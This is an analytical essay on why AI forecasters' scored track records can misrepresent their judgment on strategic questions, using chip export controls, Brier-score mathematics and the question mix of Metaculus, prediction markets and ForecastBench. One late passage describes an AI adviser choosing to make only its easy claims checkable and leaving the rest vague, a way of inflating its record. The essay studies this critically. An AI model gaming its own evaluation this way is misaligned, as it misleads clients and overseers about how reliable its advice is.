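# How question selection biases which AI judgments get a track record

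## What it takes for an AI's judgment to be scored

A track record is the scored history of a forecaster, human or AI, on questions whose answers are now known. Companies now sell AI systems designed to earn one. Such a system is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process and has it end with a probability. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best of these systems roughly matched top human forecasters by mid-2026, and people had begun to consult them as advisers.

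Someone who asks an AI whether to back a policy gets an argument, perhaps with two hundred sources, and usually has neither the time nor the expertise to check it. A record of past accuracy can substitute for that check. An Astral Codex Ten essay goes further. Most AI companies train their models to avoid giving opinions on contested matters, and the essay proposes using forecasting scores to let them give opinions again. If one method of reasoning best predicts the answers that can be graded, the essay argues, people would have grounds to trust it on controversial questions too.

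An AI's judgment can be scored only if the question will have an answer by a known date and two strangers would agree on what that answer is. Questions that meet both conditions tend to concern the near future and things somebody already counts. The judgments that decide a strategy are often vaguer and take longer to resolve, so most of them are never scored. How much can a reader infer about those judgments from a good score on the questions that were scored?

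### One piece of advice

Suppose an AI adviser tells an official that tighter chip export controls will slow a rival's AI program enough to be worthwhile. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and industry experts still disagree about whether that was wise. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes two opposing positions. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told US lawmakers in December 2026 that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written in January that China will build that industry regardless, and that selling chips to China only helps it in the meantime. Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with the Chinese labs that want them, so an official might well prefer an adviser with a track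 record and no stake in the outcome.

An official persuaded by Huang would loosen the controls, while one persuaded by Amodei would keep or tighten them. This makes the disagreement a strategic crux, an uncertain judgment that would change a major decision if it came out the other way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately looked for cruxes about the risks of AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters to find questions whose answers would significantly change their views about those risks.

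### From the advice to a question

Somebody first has to decide that the topic deserves a question. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can propose a question, and volunteer moderators review it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* allow questions about export controls but exclude some other subjects, including the deaths of individuals, most harmful acts, and events that a published forecast might itself cause or prevent. These rules are sensible for a public website, but they also exclude some topics that a security official might badly want forecast.

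The next step is operationalization, which means turning a broad concern into a resolvable question. A resolvable question asks about the future and can be settled by a stated source at a stated date. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, no or a given number. For export controls, an obvious source is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list, and each addition appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A question writer might therefore ask, "Will the department add more than 20 firms to the Entity List between 1 January and 31 March 2027?"

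Even a question this plain needs resolution criteria. International Trade Insights (2025) reports that one rule of October 2025 added 29 entries, of which 26 were entities and three were addresses, so the criteria need a sentence saying whether an address counts as a firm. They need another saying which date counts. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* describes a rule that the department filed on 23 November 2026 and scheduled for publication on the 25th, so the answer to a question with a deadline of the 24th would have depended on which of the two dates was used.

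The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) is a real example of a carefully drafted question. To count, a control had to take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026, refer to AI models, their weights or their training in the text of the regulation, apply to more than one country, and be legally enforceable. A forecaster could answer the question correctly without having any view on whether export controls work.

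The count of listed firms also tracks the tightness of the controls only loosely. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that the department made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made none between October 2025 and late June 2026. In September 2025, just before the pause, the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That brought in an estimated 20,000 firms in China alone without naming them, though the department later suspended the rule for a year. The pause itself had little to do with whether the controls were working. *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, a Reuters story in Republic World, reports that the committee had approved more than a hundred additions, but the administration held them back to avoid angering Beijing. An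 accurate forecast of the count in those months therefore reflected good judgment about the trade talks.

Several parts of the adviser's sentence, meanwhile, have no resolvable question that covers them.

- "Will slow" compares China's progress under the controls with its progress without them. Only one of those histories will happen, so no source can ever report the difference.
- "A rival's AI program" has no agreed gauge. Computing power is a natural candidate, and even there the published figures clash. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented in overseas data centers supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, puts the share at a fifth of what Chinese tech businesses use. The two may not be dividing by the same total, which is the sort of thing resolution criteria would have to pin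 down.
- "Their cost" has parts that someone can count, such as Nvidia's lost sales in a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion. Retaliation from Beijing is harder to price, and so is a stronger Chinese chip industry ten years on.
- "Enough to justify" has no source of any kind. Two people could agree on every fact about the controls and still disagree about this.

### The filter for clarity

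Question writers screen their drafts with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. Decision analysts, who devised the test, assume the clairvoyant knows all events and measurable quantities but can't make judgment calls. The Entity List question passes once its detailed terms are specified. "Enough to justify their cost" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much a year's delay is worth.

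Metaculus gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the test, and suggests replacing it with several narrower ones, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, uses the smaller example of "Will Waymo expand to London?" This question has no single answer because a press release, a testing permit and the robotaxi firm's first paying passenger could all count as expansion and could come months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. When the bet came due at the end of 2021, the bettors needed an arbiter because nobody had defined "regularly sells" or "restaurant".

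The filter also excludes questions that matter a great deal. Metaculus's checklist for moderators gives an example of a poor question, which asks whether any body of the US federal government would conclude by June 2022 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. The objection is that officials under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over whether those words amount to a conclusion. By default, Metaculus also rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose team won a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, calls the general pattern a trade-off between rigor and relevance.

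### The forecast and the wait

The AI forecaster receives the question, the criteria and the date. FutureSearch's tool also takes any background the user supplies, and returns a probability and a written rationale. Only the probability is scored, so the record will look the same whether the rationale's account of how Chinese labs get chips is shrewd or foolish.

An Astral Codex Ten essay considers whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold will succeed. To get a forecast, it replaces that goal with a weaker one, halving the rate of colds by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, FutureSearch's AI system estimated a 7% chance of this. A rival AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in past tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though three forecasters can share a mistake. The FutureSearch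 system's rationale included a warning that even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate, because the United States has no routine count of colds.

Scoring this forecast also requires waiting out its horizon, the time between making it and learning the answer, which is about 14 years. Nobody choosing an adviser today can use a score that arrives in 2040. Developers who want to compare new models quickly are even less willing to wait. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, the backtest, in which the tester takes questions whose answers are already known and asks the AI to forecast them as if from an earlier date. A backtest can't include questions that are still open on the day of the test.

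A short horizon leaves fewer questions for scoring the export-control advice, and it can also reverse the answer. Analysts and investors quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expect the latest restrictions to hurt Chinese labs in the short term. They also expect that pressure to speed the move to Chinese-made chips, which one of them thinks will become irreversible. A question that closes in 2027 would capture the first effect and miss most of the second. An adviser could build a good record on such questions by correctly predicting that controls hurt Chinese labs, and still be wrong about whether the controls were worth having.

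### Resolution and the score

When the date comes, someone looks up the answer. Some questions are thrown out at this stage. The Metaculus user Lawrence (2023) asked forecasters in *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* whether restricted chips would reach China before 2024, 2026 and 2032. That question is much closer to the crux than a count of names on a list, since controls that leak don't slow anyone much. In March 2025 the site annulled it for all three dates, and an annulled question adds nothing to anyone's record. Other questions are resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one set of questions that an AI search tool resolved.

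Each remaining forecast gets a score, most often a Brier score. For a yes-or-no question the formula is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer averages the results over all the questions, and lower is better. For example, forecasters gave a combined probability of 95% on Metaculus' *Will China have placed 5 or more U.S. companies* (2024), a question about Beijing's counterpart to the U.S. Entity List. It resolved yes, so the score was (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Had it resolved no, the score would have been 0.9025. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

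Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but the score doesn't measure skill in absolute terms. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in the past, will average 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. The second score looks much better but takes no more insight to achieve. Brier scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions.

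The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen, so about 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In a conversation recorded by Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference with a forecaster who only ever says 0.6 or 0.4. Events called 0.6 happen 60% of the time and events called 0.4 happen 40% of the time, so the calibration is perfect. The discrimination is poor, because every forecast is close to 50%. The average Brier score is 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who could say 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.09.

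An official choosing an adviser would want the second forecaster, and would be right to on questions like those in the record. The choice is harder on other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's writer asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a goal the writer's own movement had been putting a lot of money into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided that the subject was probably outside what such systems are good at, kept hoping for a treaty, and admitted that this looked bad for someone urging others to trust AI forecasters. Whether it was reasonable to discount the forecasts depends on how far skill carries over from one kind of question to another, which can't be determined from a score on the first kind alone.

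## Theory: why a record on selected questions can mislead

In the 2015 conversation with Kahneman and others, Tetlock described the trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting tournaments. Policymakers most want to know things like whether the eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends, but those questions are too broad to score. His own tournament asked about Spanish bond yields and naval clashes in the South China Sea, and he accepted that a single such answer reveals little about the eurozone or China's intentions.

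Tetlock said some critics would compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under a street lamp because the light is good there, although he dropped them somewhere else. He partly agreed. Researchers had good ways to measure the accuracy of answers but much weaker ways to measure the quality of questions, and the early tournaments had not rewarded good questions. He hoped that clusters of small questions could help answer a large one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges a ruder version of the complaint, that the first tournaments were games of trivial pursuits. It recommends a mix of questions, some easy to settle but of doubtful relevance and others clearly important but hard to settle.

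*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the intelligence agency behind Tetlock's tournament also selected questions by difficulty, picking events to which expert question writers gave between a 10% and a 90% chance. It avoided questions that were too hard, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, which almost nobody can predict better than by guessing. It also avoided questions that were too easy, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow, which almost everybody gets right. Neither kind helps to tell good forecasters from bad ones, so the rule was sensible for a contest meant to find talent, but it also kept improbable disasters out of everyone's record.

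### Average error and weighted error

The lamp comparison doesn't say how far off a record can be. A small calculation does. Sort an adviser's judgments into classes. In each class, let *n* be the number of judgments, *s* the share that somebody scores, *e* the average Brier score and *w* the importance of the class to the person taking the advice, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

- Error in the record = sum of (*n* × *s* × *e*) ÷ sum of (*n* × *s*)
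- Error weighted by importance = sum of (*w* × *e*)

The first formula counts a class in proportion to how many of its judgments somebody scored. The second counts it in proportion to how much it matters. Here is an invented example with 100 judgments:

| Class | Judgments | Share scored | Number scored | Brier score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 90% | 54 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
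| Medium | 30 | 30% | 9 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Strategic | 10 | 0% | 0 | *x* (unknown) | 0.5 |

The record's error is (54 × 0.10 + 9 × 0.18) ÷ 63, or 0.111. The weighted error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.5*x*, or 0.074 + 0.5*x*. The Brier score *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the weighted error can be anything from 0.074 to 0.574.

The weighted error would reach the top of that range only if the adviser were certain and wrong about every strategic judgment, which is hard to imagine. But it can be large in less extreme cases too. An adviser who answered 50% to every strategic question would score 0.25 on them, for a weighted error of 0.199. One who always claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time would score 0.41, for a weighted error of 0.279. The record gives the correct figure only if *x* is about 0.075, which would mean the adviser is better at strategic judgments than at routine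 ones.

Pollsters face a milder version of this problem. If a poll reaches too few young people, the standard correction is to count each young respondent more heavily. The same correction works for the medium class, which supplies only 9 of the 63 scored judgments but accounts for 60% of the importance of the two scored classes. Weighting those nine accordingly raises the average from 0.111 to 0.148. This assumes that the nine resemble the 21 medium judgments nobody scored. If question writers picked the nine because they were the clearest, and clear questions are easier, 0.148 is still too low.

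Weighting can't correct the record because it contains no strategic judgments to count more heavily. The usual method weights each case by one divided by its chance of inclusion, which is zero for these judgments. Scoring another thousand routine questions would estimate the 0.10 very precisely but add no information about *x*. For a judgment such as "enough to justify their cost", *x* may not exist. Narrowing the range requires either scoring at least a few strategic judgments or assuming something about how *x* relates to the scores on the rest.

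### How far skill carries over

People who trust a track record usually make that assumption without stating it. They suppose that an adviser who beats its rivals on the scored questions will beat them on the others too. This is a claim about transfer, the extent to which skill on one kind of question predicts skill on another, and it concerns an adviser's standing among its rivals, which can stay high even where everybody's error is large. The theory of mental testing supplies a formula:

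Expected standing on unscored questions = latent correlation × √reliability × observed standing

A forecaster's standing is how many standard deviations better they are than the average forecaster. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill; the rest is luck. The latent correlation is the correlation between skill on the scored questions and skill on the unscored ones, with the effect of luck removed.

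Suppose an adviser's record is 2 standard deviations above average, the reliability is 0.64, and the latent correlation is 0.5. Some of that good record was probably luck, so the best estimate of the adviser's true skill on the scored questions is lower, at √0.64 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. The best estimate of its skill on the unscored questions is half of that, or 0.8 standard deviations above average, because the latent correlation is 0.5.

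If skill follows a bell curve, the adviser ranks above about 98% of forecasters on the record, but its expected skill on the unscored questions ranks above about 79%. That is still a reason to prefer it to an adviser with no record. However, the same assumptions leave about a one in five chance that it is worse than average on the questions that matter.

A longer record raises the reliability. Only evidence about other kinds of question can raise the correlation. For an adviser with an observed standing of 2, the formula gives:

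| Latent correlation | Expected standing, reliability 0.64 | Expected standing, reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.8 |

Removing all luck from the record moves the middle case only from 0.8 to 1.0. If the correlation is zero, even a very long record is no reason to trust the adviser. The case for trust therefore depends on the correlation, which nobody can work out from the record itself. Researchers have measured how skill transfers between some kinds of task in people, but they can't do the same for judgments that never resolve, because those judgments can't be scored.

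The formula also needs three assumptions. The relationship between the two kinds of skill must be roughly linear. The luck in the record must be unrelated to skill on the unscored questions. And the adviser must come from the population in which the correlation was measured, which is doubtful for an AI if that population was human. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of a language model's score may come from human forecasts that were in its training data or that it found by searching. Copying betting odds works well on questions that have a betting market, but a model can't do this on a strategic question that nobody has put to a crowd.

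Track records are also less reliable than people tend to expect. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Even a forecaster who knew all of those probabilities would have an expected average squared error of 0.1675, and luck would typically shift that average by about 0.018 in either direction. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) compares a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points with one whose probabilities are typically off by 20. The better forecaster wins only about 75% of the time.

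Questions that share a cause make this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI in September 2024 answering dozens of questions about American politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler assumes one winner and answers everything accordingly. The gambler has about an even chance of a superb score. A buyer who compares many AIs and picks the top scorer may well pick a lucky gambler. A hundred questions about one election can provide little more evidence of forecasting skill than a single question.

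### What the scoring rule favors

Even with a perfectly balanced set of questions, the Brier score would give some kinds of skill more credit than others. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. Knowing only the base rates earns the familiar 0.25 and 0.0475, or about 0.149 overall. Now compare two improvements:

- A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events, and no insight into the coin-flips, scores 0 and 0.25. The average is 0.125.
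- A forecaster with no insight into the rare events, and some skill on the coin-flips, scores 0.0475 and 0.15. The average is about 0.10.

The second forecaster ranks clearly ahead on the leaderboard, but the first predicted every rare event in the set. If those events were bank failures or epidemics, most officials would have preferred the first forecaster's advice.

Scoring 0.15 on the coin-flips still takes skill, however. A well-calibrated forecaster would have to sort them into events that are about 82% likely and events that are about 18% likely. Paleka and colleagues also claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. That holds by a small margin for events with a 1% chance. It is false in their own example, where telling 40% from 60% would improve the coin-flip score by just 0.01, while perfect foresight about the 5% events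 would improve the score on those events by 0.0475. The bias toward middling probabilities is real, but its size depends on how rare the rare events are.

The Brier score penalizes small errors in probability lightly, which matters most when a small probability should change a decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Presumably he would have done a good deal. If 10% was the right figure, an analyst who stayed at 1% would have an expected Brier score only 0.0081 worse than one who said 10%, because the expected penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. An analyst who says 50% when the true probability is 59% gets the same expected penalty, but few decisions depend on that difference.

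Other scoring rules treat small probabilities differently. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so it severely penalizes calling something nearly impossible when it then occurs. Tetlock and colleagues suggest it for catastrophic risks. But if a record contains no catastrophes, an adviser who dismisses them all will look good under either rule.

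### Whether it happens and how bad it is

A yes-or-no question also leaves out the size of the outcome. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish "binaries", which either happen or don't, from exposures whose payoff can take many values, which they call "vanilla" after ordinary stock options. They argue that most real-life exposures are vanilla, and that decision-makers often mistake them for binaries.

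Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints the paper's opening, including two of its examples. A forecast that a company will be profitable is correct whether the company earns one dollar or ten billion. In the early twentieth century, a few observers saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. Someone who had put a high probability on "war between the great powers by 1920" would have an excellent Brier score on that question even if they had expected a short campaign.

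Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will go up but bets on a fall. The boss is furious when he finds out, but the forecast and the bet are consistent. If, to use invented numbers, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but the average result is a loss of 2.3%. Betting on a rise every day would therefore produce a better forecasting record than betting on a fall, but would lose money on average.

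The gap can be very large when outcomes have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than a bell curve implies. Let *K* be a threshold and *p* the chance that a loss exceeds it. For a bell curve with a high threshold, the expected loss from such events is close to *K* × *p*, because most losses above *K* are only slightly above it. For a fat tail of the kind Taleb studies, the chance of exceeding *K* shrinks in proportion to *K* raised to the power −α, and the expected loss is *K* × *p* multiplied by α ÷ (α − 1). With α at 3 the multiplier is 1.5. With α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, it is about 7.7. If deaths in wars followed such a curve, wars that killed more than a million people would on average kill 1.5 million in the first case and 7.7 million in the second. Two forecasters could both give the correct chance of such a war, and so be equally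 accurate on every yes-or-no question about the million mark, while one expects about five times as many deaths as the other.

One fix is to ask about several thresholds, such as one million, ten million and a hundred million deaths. Even three or four would expose a forecaster who had no idea of scale. Taleb points out that matching an open-ended exposure exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets, but a user choosing an adviser doesn't need an exact match. The harder problem is that events above the highest thresholds almost never happen, so it would take decades or centuries to get the scores that matter most.

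Taleb draws a stronger conclusion, that under some conditions a good record on yes-or-no questions probably signals worse real-world performance. Tetlock said in 2015 that their joint paper had not reconciled their positions, and by 2022 he was answering Taleb's charge that the research on superforecasters was a masquerade. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the program set out to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, and had never tried to measure extreme risks. They compared dismissing it for that to dismissing a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because patients still can't see predators miles away. They also argued that no government can afford to prepare for every disaster, so somebody has to rank the dangers, and any ranking rests on probabilities, stated or not.

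In the same reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows where the gains run out. Their rough figures show why. To catch half of the events that happen, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm on about 16% of those that don't, and an ordinary forecaster on about 31%. When events happen half the time, the superforecaster raises roughly one false alarm for every three correct ones. If only one event in a thousand happens, the superforecaster raises about 320 false alarms for each correct one, even assuming no loss of skill. The ordinary forecaster would raise about 620, nearly twice as many, but a government still couldn't act on every warning from the superforecaster.

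Taleb (2023) answered in *The Probability Conflation* that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for assessing extreme risks. For someone choosing an adviser, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that a good tournament score is weak evidence of how well someone judges catastrophes. Tetlock's side has the stronger argument about ordinary decisions, where losses are limited in practice and somebody has to set priorities. Many strategic questions fall between ordinary decisions and catastrophes. The advice on chip controls, for example, depended on how long the delay would be and how much it would cost, and an adviser could correctly predict a delay and a cost but badly misjudge the size of both.

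### Who chooses the questions

Forecasters do some of the selecting themselves, because many platforms let them choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that an average Brier score rewards people for skipping uncertain questions. If a forecaster's average is *p*(1 − *p*), answering any question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p* worsens that average in expectation, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly.

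Suppose a forecaster has an excellent average score of 0.09 and knows that a certain coup has a 30% chance of happening. Forecasting 30% has an expected score of 0.21, so the forecaster can expect a better average by skipping the question. Any forecast strictly between 30% and 70% will worsen the average whatever happens, because its best possible score is worse than 0.3², or 0.09. The scoring therefore discourages the forecast that an official worried about the coup would want.

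Some platforms score forecasters against the crowd, and this changes which questions a forecaster should avoid. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants a good average margin over the crowd should then skip questions where the crowd is already nearly right. Skipping these is less harmful, since it directs effort to questions where the crowd needs correcting, but the record still covers only selected questions.

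Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, although one might expect the choosiest people to have the best records. They extended a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts to include which questions the person chose to answer, and this improved the estimates. *An IRT forecasting model*, a related analysis of Tetlock's tournament that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, is consistent with this finding. Its estimates of skill from the first three years predicted both accuracy and activity in the fourth year better than raw Brier scores did.

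So a person's choice of questions reflects skill as well as cherry-picking, probably because answering many questions takes time and interest, which good forecasters tend to have. Some people may still avoid hard questions, but in this kind of contest, answering many questions is on balance a sign of skill.

Some evidence also suggests that inexperienced people are bad at cherry-picking questions. In one of two experiments described in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (2021), 270 novices recruited online each forecast three questions. Some were assigned their three, while others picked from menus of up to 25. Those with more choice were no more accurate. Earlier research had found that choice does help crowds answer general-knowledge questions, probably because people can tell whether they know a fact. It is harder for them to tell whether they are good at predicting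 the price of gold. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit from choice. All 25 questions were also due to resolve within about six weeks, so the results don't show how people would choose between a routine question and a strategic one.

An AI adviser that decides which of its own claims to make checkable differs from these people in two ways. First, it can answer another question for a few dollars at most and without any patience, so a long list of answers is no longer a sign of dedication. Second, it writes the questions as well as the answers. A tournament player chooses from questions somebody else wrote, so anyone can see which ones the player skipped. An adviser writing a report for a client can attach a date and a probability to "the department will publish new rules by March" and leave "the controls will weaken China's position" too vague to check. Only the first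 claim will enter its record, and the record won't show that the second was left out.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Sempere and Lawsen's theorem implies that if developers train or select an adviser for a low average Brier score on the claims it chooses to make checkable, the versions that do best will be precise where they are nearly certain and vague elsewhere. An AI may also be much better than the novices at telling which questions are easy for it, particularly after training on thousands of resolved ones. The people selling it have their own reasons to be selective about questions. A comment in the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* suggests that a firm trying to build a reputation could learn to pose questions that look harder than they are.

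A tester can remove some of an adviser's freedom to choose questions by having outsiders write them and requiring an answer to every one, with a skipped question scored as if the adviser had said 50%. That makes comparisons between advisers fairer, but the outsiders still have to write questions that somebody can settle. A client would need a list of every judgment in the adviser's report, including the vague ones, to work out what share the record covers.

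## Audits of questions written by people

The main public contests for AI forecasters already have outsiders write the questions. Two of the best known are FutureEval, from Metaculus, and ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock belongs to. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a result that a seller of AI advice would advertise prominently. A buyer would want to know what the questions were about, who wrote them, and what those writers had reason to leave out.

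### Sponsors and platform staff

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, sponsored the tournament that Tetlock's team won, and people in the intelligence community supplied the questions for the first two years. In the third year, Tetlock said, they handed the job to his project, which gave it to a team of political scientists. IARPA included a few economic questions but never made beating the financial markets a goal. Tetlock admitted that his project therefore hadn't shown that superforecasters can reliably beat a large, active market, which is one of the first things an investor would ask about.

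The RAND Forecasting Initiative still asks questions of this type. Those that resolved in early 2026 include whether North Korea would test a missile in February or March, and whether the European Union would import at least 19 billion cubic meters of Russian gas in the second half of 2025.

Metaculus's writers need questions that resolve soon, because a contest with prizes has to end. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes a season that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with questions opening one at a time, two hours apart. All of them had to resolve by the end of May, so every forecast had a horizon of less than five months. The 327 questions covered 17 subject categories, including Metaculus itself. Some asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, what gasoline would cost in April, and whether the US government would be treating the AI company Anthropic as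 a supply chain risk on 1 May.

Metaculus (2026) said at FutureEval's launch that the benchmark measures "decision-relevant forecasting ability". That is true for some decisions. A trucking firm cares about the price of gasoline in April, and a government contractor that uses Anthropic's models would have cared a lot about the question on supply chain risk. But a company deciding whether to build a factory, or a government deciding whether to keep its chip controls, needs forecasts for years that this contest can't cover.

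### Market operators and their users

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and choose their own questions, while Manifold uses play money and lets users write the questions. An operator earns nothing from a question that nobody trades, which gives it a reason to prefer questions that are exciting and settle quickly.

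Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, examined every Polymarket and Kalshi market from January 2024 to early March 2026 for Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Sports accounted for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections accounted for more than 80% on Polymarket. Of roughly 194,000 markets, Schwarz judged 6,797 (3.5%) potentially useful to anyone besides the bettors. Only about a quarter of the markets in his sample lasted 90 days or more.

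The 3.5% figure depends on some debatable choices. Schwarz excluded whole categories, including weather, stocks and company earnings, though he conceded that earnings forecasts could be useful in principle. His company also sells a rival product. Still, these exclusions left 13,500 markets, which he then judged one by one, and accepting all of them would raise the figure only to 7%.

Markets on AI show how a question about an important subject can still be uninformative. Kalshi runs a weekly market on which AI is best and settles it by a public vote on a site called Arena. Schwarz doubts that anyone choosing an AI supplier or writing a law about AI could learn much from it, because a week is too short and the vote is a poor measure of ability.

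Operators have also been slow to offer conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event given that another happens, although these are the most directly relevant to policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, this is because the operator has to refund everyone if the condition never comes true, and because such questions attract fewer customers than new kinds of sports betting.

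Users who write their own questions have different interests from sponsors. Paleka and colleagues cite "Will I go to the gym today?" as typical of the many personal questions on Manifold. No sponsor would pay for a forecast of that, but the question can be resolved, so it could end up in someone's track record.

### Templates and ForecastBench

The easiest way to write questions is to write a sentence with blanks and have a program fill them in from a database. For example, the program could generate questions about whether a region will see more conflict next month than it did last month. The questions can only cover what the database records. The database supplies the regions, the dates and eventually the answers, so nobody has to settle disputes about how a question resolved.

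ForecastBench mixes templates with questions taken from other platforms. Paleka and colleagues reprint a breakdown of its question bank from 2024:

| Source | Type | Questions | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED (armed conflicts) | Data series | 3,220 | Security and defense (all) |
| Polymarket | Platform | 914 | Sports (468) |
| Metaculus | Platform | 722 | Science and technology (172) |
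| Yahoo! Finance | Data series | 509 | Economics and business (all) |
| Wikipedia | Data series | 428 | Health and biology (215) |
| Manifold | Platform | 372 | Other (151) |
| FRED (US economy) | Data series | 166 | Economics and business (all) |
| DBnomics | Data series | 52 | Environment and energy (all) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Platform | 19 | Other (6) |

Data series supplied 4,375 of the 6,402 questions, and one of them, a conflict database, supplied half of the total. Only 335 questions, about 5%, concerned politics and governance, while twice as many concerned sports. The RAND program, whose questions are the sort a foreign ministry might ask, contributed 19.

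These figures describe the bank, but the organizers draw each test from it in different proportions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) described a draw of 1,000 questions every two weeks, made up of 500 single questions and 500 pairs. Half of each group came from the platforms and half from the data series. Conflict questions could therefore make up no more than half of a test, however many were in the bank.

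By August 2026 the tests were smaller but had the same balance. In *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis of the benchmark's scores, Dominus (2026) counts 500 questions per round, 250 of each type. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the same nine sources in July as in 2024. It also announced plans to update the data questions in the fall and to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. Answers to the quantile questions would begin to show whether a forecaster has any sense of scale.

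The scoring changes the proportions again, because the overall score gives equal weight to the average scores on the two question types. From the July 2024 round, the only one superforecasters took part in, 57 of their platform questions and 521 of their data questions have resolved. Each platform question therefore carries about nine times the weight of a data question.

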